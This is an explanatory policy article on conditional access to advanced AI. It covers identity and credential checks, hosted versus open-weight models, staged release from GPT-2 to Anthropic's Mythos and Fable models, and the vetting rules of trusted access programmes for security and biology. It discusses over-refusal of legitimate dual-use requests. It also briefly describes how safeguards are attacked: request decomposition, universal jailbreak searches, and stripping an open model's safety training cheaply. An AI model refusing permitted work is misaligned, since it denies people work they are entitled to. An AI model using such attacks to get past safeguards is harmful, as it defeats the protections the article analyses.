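# Making access to advanced capability conditional on demonstrated values or obligations

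## What does it mean to make access to a capability conditional?

Conditional access means granting a capability only to applicants who meet stated conditions, and withdrawing it if they stop meeting them. The capability may be an AI model, the computing power used to build one, or nuclear technology. In a long-running debate among philosophers, it is a drug or genetic change that would sharpen a healthy person's mind. Companies, governments and treaty bodies act as grantors, the parties that control a capability and set the terms.

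Security testing is a current example of conditional access. Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. AI models can do much of this work, but the generally available versions often refuse because an intruder would make the same requests. Through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm can use Claude models with fewer of these refusals. A representative shows government photo ID, and the firm provides its business registration number and evidence of its trade, such as a testing accreditation. The firm normally also has to let Anthropic retain data on how its staff use the models. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

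### The parts of a scheme

Any arrangement like this one has seven parts. An applicant wants a capability that a grantor controls. The grantor sets a condition, collects evidence that the applicant meets it, monitors what the applicant does afterwards, and can impose a sanction.

Banks made access conditional on customer checks before AI companies did. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) traces know-your-customer (KYC) checks to the banking sector, which developed them as a standard for identifying and verifying clients. In American banking, these checks cover what a customer intends as well as who the customer is. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, a guidance page from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, lists four core requirements. A bank must verify its customer's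 identity and, if the customer is a company, the identity of anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it and of someone who controls it. The bank must also understand the purpose of the relationship and keep monitoring for suspicious transactions.

| Part | Testing firm seeking a less restricted model | Company opening a US bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Anthropic | The bank, under federal rules |
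| Applicant | The firm | The company |
| Capability | Claude with fewer refusals on security work | An account, and with it the means to move money |
| Condition | A real business in the testing trade that keeps to authorised work | Known owners and a purpose the bank understands |
| Evidence | Photo ID, registration number, accreditation | Proof of identity for the owners and a controlling individual |
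| Monitoring | Retained data, with human review of automated flags | Continuing checks for suspicious transactions |
| Sanction | Narrower access, or none | A report to the authorities |

One party can hold more than one role. An AI developer that publishes a frontier safety framework ties its own further development or release to safety measures, so it is both grantor and applicant. Under the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, the applicants are states, and international inspectors monitor compliance. Some schemes barely have one of the parts. For example, a website that asks visitors to tick a box confirming they are over 18 sets a condition but gets almost no evidence that they meet it.

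### Four kinds of condition

A condition on access can concern identity, standing, obligation or values, and each requires different evidence. Suppose a virologist wants an AI company to give her detailed answers about dangerous pathogens, which its public model is set not to provide.

An applicant's passport, perhaps with a matching live photograph, establishes who she is but not whether she knows how to handle a pathogen. It gives the company a person to hold responsible. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a system of this kind for AI models and expects ID checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators after an incident. The proposal also reserves the riskiest biological questions for people who hold a biosafety certificate. This is a condition of standing, meaning that the grantor relies on the judgement of another body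 that has already examined the applicant and issued a licence or credential. How much the credential proves depends on how well the grantor can confirm it with the issuer. Anthropic asks for links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

An obligation is a duty that the applicant accepts in return for access. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a security programme called Daybreak whose members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or share it with outsiders. No document can prove in advance that someone will keep a duty, so the grantor starts with only a signature and later has whatever evidence it gathers through monitoring. Grantors also accept signed statements about facts that they could in principle inspect. A statement of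 this kind, in which the applicant declares that a condition is met, is called an attestation, and the grantor may or may not check it.

Demonstrated values are harder to define. The grantor wants evidence of the virologist's character or intentions, as distinct from her name, her certificate and her promises. She could offer a clean record, good references and a sensible account of her research, but a careful person planning an attack could offer the same. The closest Anthropic's programme comes to testing values is a background check on staff, which looks for past misconduct and which the employer runs and attests to. Philosophers who would make cognitive enhancement conditional on moral enhancement ask for something much more ambitious, proof that a person is disposed to act well.

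Most working schemes condition access only on identity, standing and obligation. OpenAI uses the word "trust" to describe its programme, but the information its reviewers may request is mostly about the organisation, its security capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use.

### Models, weights and the power to withdraw

Whether a grantor can take a capability back depends on the form in which it provides it. An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs. Developers train it on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each node in the model's network affects the next. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. Safeguards are the protections a developer adds: further training so that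 the model refuses dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use.

With hosted access, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send requests to those servers over the internet. The developer can therefore log or filter each request, or stop serving an account by changing its settings. Withdrawing access affects only future use. The customer keeps whatever the model has already produced, and may have collected enough answers to train an imitation of it.

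An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine, so the developer receives no requests to log or refuse. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit its rate of use, revoke access to it, issue safety updates or investigate abuse. The user can also retrain the copy until it no longer refuses anything. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. The user can then share the altered copy with others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the release of weights as irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)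 treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern, because the copies cross borders.

The idea of attaching conditions to the use of AI models by hosting them goes back to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Discussion at that time was mostly about publication and which parts of a research project (code, weights, a description of the method) a developer should withhold. Shevlane observed that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can allow certain uses of the tool without giving people the information needed to copy it.

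Withholding some of the information needed to run a model works badly by comparison, because a user who knows enough to run it for good purposes also knows enough to run it for bad ones. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users either couldn't generate text or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot.

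Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be technical or procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI approved users before giving them access and classed proposed applications as generally safe, forbidden or subject to individual review. Developers can also structure access to software that runs on a user's own machine, using licence keys that expire or weights that work only with a secret key. Shevlane considered these methods likely to be less secure than hosting the model, and they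 don't let the developer directly see what the user does.

The same contrast appears one step earlier in the supply chain, in access to computing power, or compute, the specialised chips and infrastructure that train and run models. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the amount of compute used in training had grown 55 million-fold since 2010. Few developers can afford to own that much, so many rent it from cloud companies. Once a government lets a chip go abroad, it cannot retrieve the chip or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud company can see how much compute each customer uses and cut the customer off at any moment.

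Open-weight models also limit what conditions on hosted ones can achieve. The British government's AI safety institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that gap holds and developers keep publishing weights, an applicant refused access today can get a comparable model within a year, with no enforceable conditions. On that evidence, conditions on a hosted model give defenders a head start of several months. That may matter a good deal in cybersecurity, where defenders have to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

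### Why one rule for everyone works badly

Dual use, where the same capability serves harmless and harmful ends, makes it difficult for a grantor to set one rule for everybody instead of making access conditional. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may intend to repair the code or to attack whoever runs it, and the request is worded the same either way. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have slowed down people working in good faith.

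In Wybitul's biology example, a vaccine designer might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A model that refuses both fails the vaccine designer (an over-refusal), while one that answers both helps the other person (an under-refusal). Attackers exploit under-refusals by decomposition, which means splitting a request the model would certainly refuse into unremarkable questions that it answers individually. Better text filters do not solve this, because the evidence of purpose in a conversation comes from the user, who can make it up. Wybitul concludes that reliable evidence has to come from outside the conversation, through checks on the person.

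Suppose 1,000 people want a capability, 999 of them would each do one unit of good with it, and the remaining one would do 10,000 units of harm. Giving everyone access would do more harm than good, but refusing everyone would lose 999 units of good. If access requires passing a check, and 900 of the honest people pass while the other 99 fail or never apply, the good those 99 would have done is lost. Granting access to those who pass still does more good than harm as long as the malicious applicant's chance of passing is below 900 in 10,000, or about one in eleven. If the possible harm is a hundred times greater, the chance has to be below about one in 1,100. The case for conditions therefore depends on how well the check separates honest applicants from malicious ones, and the check has to be much better where the worst outcome is a pandemic than where it is a stolen database.

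The burden on honest users depends on where the grantor puts the check. If a public model already refuses a request, adding a verification route leaves them no worse off, because they can accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. If the grantor requires proof for answers that anyone can get now, every honest user bears a burden. Wybitul thinks this burden is small for pathogen biology. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries, while one existing set of filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Wybitul's framework is a proposal, and these figures measure only inconvenience, not how many attackers a check would stop.

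*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) develops the same approach for cybersecurity. The model would block most users' requests to develop attacks, but would allow them from authorised researchers who had passed know-your-customer (KYC) checks and accepted heavier logging. Anthropic and OpenAI now run broadly similar programmes.

### Verification and enforcement

Any condition can be judged by whether it can be verified and enforced. Verification means finding out whether the applicant meets the condition, both at the start and later on. Enforcement means penalizing an applicant who breaks it, for example by removing access. Some conditions allow both, such as OpenAI's requirement that individual members of Daybreak protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI's systems can detect the key, and a member who removes it can lose approval and have to apply again.

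Other conditions are easy to verify or easy to enforce, but not both. Daybreak's rule against testing other people's systems without permission is easy to enforce, since OpenAI can close an account, but hard to verify, because a request to probe a server looks the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, acknowledges that the identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says they add to the model's other safeguards. With downloaded weights, enforcement can be the harder part. A developer may learn from a news report that somebody has broken the licence, and may even win damages in court, while the copy keeps running.

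## What must be shown before a model is released more widely?

Staged release means making a model available to successively wider groups, with a review of evidence between stages. Applicants outside the current group often cannot get in by proving who they are, and must wait until the developer opens the next stage. That decision depends mostly on what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

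The developer's own staff normally get access first and measure the model's abilities, especially those that could cause serious harm. The developer then picks some outside users, either because they are good at finding problems or because they have the most urgent use for the model, and their experience adds to the evidence. The developer usually decides whether that evidence is good enough to widen access. The next stage may involve more people, a larger version of the model, or a version with different safeguards.

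Companies also phase in products when they are short of computing power, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it limited how long subscribers could use a new model at no extra cost. That kind of rollout depends on capacity and needs no evidence about safety.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and on 14 February 2019 published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. From May it also shared the larger versions privately with researchers who studied misuse and detection.

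OpenAI reported in November that people found the model's text convincing. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the previous version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had named the factors it weighed, such as signs of misuse and the chance that others would replicate the model, but it had not said what level of any factor would allow or block the next stage.

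In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, replicated GPT-2 and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. After that, OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere.

GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers OpenAI's decision to delay its release reasonable at the time but calls it a general precaution, since OpenAI did not know what effect the model would have. By contrast, Anthropic had a specific reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic can also withdraw access after widening it, because it hosts its models, whereas OpenAI published GPT-2's weights. This makes it less risky for Anthropic to widen access on incomplete evidence.

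### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic called its first group of outside users Project Glasswing. The table gives the main stages in 2026.

| Date | Release | Who could use it | Condition for opening the stage | Met, or declared met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff | A 24-hour review of the risk to internal systems | Declared met |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Work on critical software, with use limited to cybersecurity | Anthropic chose the members |
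| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Anthropic's security requirements | Left to Anthropic to check for each one |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse | Declared met, with test results |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users, up to about 200 organisations | Existing membership | Met |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public; certain vetted US organisations | Adequate safeguards; vetting | Declared met; decided case by case |
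| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public; vetted organisations | Adequate safeguards; vetting | Declared met; decided case by case |

In its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic explained why it did not release the model for general use. The model could find zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, and write working attacks on them without human help. It had done so in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

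Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to restrict the model. Under that policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic concluded that this risk remained low. Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic was free to reverse it.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the company needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before making models of this class generally available. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. The announcement did not specify a test the safeguards had to pass or a score that would count as success. It did promise a public report within 90 days, which Anthropic delivered after 45.

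That report, the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company had safeguards strong enough for models like this. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated that the company had yet to develop them. A week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this had happened, less than three months after Anthropic had judged all existing safeguards insufficient. The testing was presumably well advanced by 2 June, but outsiders could not have known from that day's announcement that Anthropic was about to declare the condition met.

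According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a new model with the same weights, not versions of Mythos Preview. The new model scored modestly above Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train an imitation of the model. When a classifier detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic said happened in less than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity blocks.

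Anthropic published several results in support of the release. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. An external partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing.

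Anthropic conceded that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. This is a weaker standard than reliably preventing misuse, and whether Fable 5 meets it depends partly on monitoring after release. The evidence was substantial and some of it came from outsiders, but Anthropic wrote the condition, chose the standard of proof and declared the result.

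A US export control order interrupted access to both models later in June. Anthropic then widened access again, partly by limiting what users receive. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot give the model instructions, such as to write an attack. This lets many more organisations benefit from the model without passing the checks for direct access.

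The September release relaxed one restriction on the public model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, any user can now look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1, but its safeguards still block riskier work such as writing attacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. eWeek reported in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into an expanded version of its Cyber Verification Program.

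Version 5.2 kept the split between public and restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a public model that passes many cybersecurity and biology questions to weaker models, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organisations. Anthropic has never released the model to the general public without these safeguards. For organisations that want the full cyber capabilities, staged release has gradually become vetting of individual applicants.

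### The argument that staging buys time

Anthropic justified Glasswing mainly by arguing that it gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

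Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can reach higher levels (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later at lower cost. Pilz and colleagues say leading developers should use their lead to assess new risks, and governments should prepare defences before the capability spreads.

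In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues that permanently preventing the spread would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fall, so she would rather use that time to make society more resilient.

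On this view, the end of the interval depends mostly on competitors and those who publish weights, not on the developer that stages a release. The developer can only let defenders start early and keep attackers from using its own model in the meantime. Even this requires access to stay restricted, but outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it launched.

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the benefit depends on speed. Suppose defenders with early access face 10,000 serious flaws. They need a month to confirm the first ones and write repairs, and users need another month to install each repair. The number of flaws closed before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model is then the monthly repair rate × (lag − 2), where the lag is the number of months between defenders getting access and attackers getting that model.

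| Lag before an open-weight match | Repairs per month | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 500 | 1,000 |
| 6 months | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10 months | 500 | 4,000 |
| 6 months | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Shortening the lag from six months to four halves the benefit because of the two fixed months. Doubling the repair rate helps as much as adding four months of lag, and defenders have more influence over the repair rate than over the lag. In every row, most of the flaws are still open when the attackers catch up.

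### How long is the lag?

The latest measurement, from October 2026, is in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

In July, AISI published the British estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. The estimate is a range because the gap depends on the task. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. An attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion is therefore further behind than one who needs help with a single step. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also compared GLM-5.2's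 cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks.

Lag estimates also depend on whether the test data are public. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months where the data were private and four to six months where they were public. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may make open models look better than they are.

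At the average lag of six to seven months after launch, Mythos Preview would be matched in October or early November 2026. A model that is unusually far ahead may take longer to match, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Competitors with closed models can also catch up sooner. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

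### How fast did defenders act?

Defenders found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

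Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November, listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, of which maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. These figures cover all Claude models, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them.

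The dashboard had shown 421 patched flaws in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). At the implied rate of roughly 100 repairs a month, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. If the measured lag of open-weight models applies to Mythos Preview, they will match it long before then.

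Outsiders can verify only part of this record. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details that does not reveal them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. The hash does not show that the flaw was serious. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined the flaws whose records included severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed records, fewer than half the number on the dashboard.

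In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Schneier also said that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's results count against that claim, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The complaint about patching has held up better, at least for open-source software.

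Early access helped most where an organisation had the staff to repair its own code, as Mozilla did. Such organisations can also move quickly with a public model. Business customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November, according to Anthropic's dashboard.

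## What must a user prove to get a less restricted model?

A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Anthropic and OpenAI run such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), access to models is now a source of advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, so firms have commercial as well as technical reasons to apply.

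### Anthropic's three tiers

Most defensive work needs no special access. Anyone can ask Anthropic's public models to review code or patch a known flaw. The Cyber Verification Program is for people whose work the safeguards block, such as a tester who has to write an exploit (a working attack) to show that a flaw is real. The program had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers.

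| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting intrusions, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
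| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of a track record in testing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
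| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Multi-factor authentication means signing in with something besides a password. An API key is a code that lets software use the model without a person signing in. Anthropic cares about both because a thief who takes over a member's account also gets the member's access. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access members will also need a phishing-resistant sign-in method, which a fake login page cannot capture, and must stop using API keys that stay valid for long periods.

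No tier removes every limit. At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working). The programme also doesn't change the biology safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about pathogens gets the same refusals as before.

The proof of a track record depends on the kind of applicant. A company with its own red team, a group that attacks the company's systems to test them, can submit the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report or a current security certificate, along with evidence of the team's skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm needs only one item, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that credits the firm with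 finding the flaw.

Specialized Access is the only tier in which Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. These reviews are in-depth, so Anthropic sets no target time for them. Running a power grid does not qualify a company for this tier, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Officials may know things about an applicant that are not in any public register. However, Anthropic's terms do not specify what the officials check or whether they can veto an application, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government's involvement adds.

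### OpenAI's security programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published in April, gives the guiding principle that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. The early members it named were mostly large banks and technology companies, including Bank of America, Cisco and Nvidia. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

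Daybreak Blue covers much the same work as Anthropic's Defense Access, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and OpenAI accepts new applications for it only from organisations. The tier also determines which models refuse less. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but need Red approval to get fewer from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and an organisation's software can reach it only from network addresses on an agreed list.

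An individual applicant must have a paid account protected by a physical security key before the identity check can begin. The identity company Persona conducts the check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona reviews a government ID, runs know-your-customer checks and assesses signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.

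OpenAI does not tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and its support staff cannot overturn the decision. This secrecy makes it harder for an impostor to adjust a second attempt, but also harder for outsiders to judge how well the check works. The verification process has failed at least once. After correcting a technical fault in it, OpenAI removed Blue access from some people, apologised, and told them to apply again.

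OpenAI reviews organisations separately, considering their identity, the risks, the planned use and how much they could strengthen security for others. The last factor is more about usefulness than trustworthiness. A bank with a large security team may do well on it even if its staff are no more honest than a small firm's.

The organisation also signs a contract. An August 2026 version, in English, appears on the Albanian edition of OpenAI's application page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*. The organisation warrants that its answers are true, promises to report any material change in them, and limits access to its own staff who have a valid need. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects that anyone has used its access without permission or for an unapproved purpose, and it bears the cost of certain claims arising from misuse. The organisation is therefore responsible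 for supervising people whom OpenAI has never checked individually.

### Biology programmes

A security tester can show that a client has given permission to attack a system. Biology has no close equivalent. Nobody owns the influenza virus, so nobody can authorise questions about it. OpenAI instead looks at whether the research fits the institution and whether the institution supervises its staff.

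OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for using its general models with fewer biology restrictions. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. Their research purpose must also be consistent with the organisation's mission. A vaccine institute asking about antibodies would easily meet this condition, while an advertising agency would need to explain why it was asking. The permitted purposes are broad and include drug development, public health, supervised teaching and assessing life-science investments.

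OpenAI also sets conditions on how the organisation is run. It must have:

- policies on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel;
- basic controls on insider risk, meaning the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it;
- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

Insider-risk controls include periodically reviewing who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and checking backgrounds where appropriate. The organisation must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. These conditions address a weakness of institutional approval: a respectable laboratory may employ someone untrustworthy. But the applicant confirms that the controls exist by ticking boxes on the form. The 24-hour deadline is also of little use unless the laboratory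 notices the misuse, which depends on the same self-reported controls.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of specialised life-science models, has its own application route. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for more advanced work and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, apparently to make up for lighter vetting.

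Approval to use GPT-Rosalind covers internal work by authorised staff. Buying a subscription does not grant approval. Laboratories at American universities can apply through their lead scientist. One laboratory's approval does not extend to others at the same university, even if their staff have email addresses from that university.

As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind, requires an organisation to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit and to have strong governance and tight control of access. The person who submits the form must also pass a government ID check. The research requirement is the closest any of OpenAI's conditions comes to asking for good values, but it concerns the purpose of the organisation's research, and a laboratory can satisfy it by describing its projects.

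Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In August 2026, the company said in *Expanding support for scientists* that its public Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. It was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to the restricted Mythos models, and had begun to enrol participants. Researchers can now apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

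### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with eight employees applies for Red Team Access. It has been in business for three years, but has no accreditation and no credit in the public catalogue of flaws. It therefore has to meet both the general conditions and every condition on a longer list that Anthropic sets for smaller firms.

The table labels each item with the strongest check Anthropic's terms allow for. "Outside source" means Anthropic can confirm the item with someone other than the applicant. "Document" means the firm produces a record, and "attested" means Anthropic has only the firm's statement.

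| What the firm must supply | What supports it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the person applying | Government photo ID, perhaps with a live selfie | Document |
| Legal name, address and registration number | Company register | Outside source |
| Registration at least one year old | Company register | Outside source |
| Public information about its testing services | Usually the firm's own website | Document |
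| At least two testers with offensive security certificates | The issuers' directories | Outside source |
| Proof of work in the past 12 months | A redacted contract or test report, or a client reference | Document |
| What the team does and how it will use Claude | The firm's description | Attested |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound traffic | The firm's statement | Attested |
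| Control of API keys | The firm's statement, then a setting that Anthropic's software can read | Attested at first |
| Background checks on staff | The firm's statement | Attested |
| How it will serve clients, and which company officer signs off | The firm's description | Attested |

The outside sources show that the company exists, that it is at least a year old, and that two named people have passed difficult exams, but not that those two people work there. If an issuer has no public directory, the firm has to upload the certificates, so the evidence for this item is also a document the firm supplies.

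Proof of recent work is harder to judge. A testing firm has to redact its reports because they describe weaknesses in a client's systems, but the redactions remove the names and details Anthropic would need to confirm that the test took place. A client reference is easier to confirm, if Anthropic contacts the client.

Background checks are the only item on the list that directly concerns character. They are also among the hardest for Anthropic to confirm, because the employer chooses what to look for.

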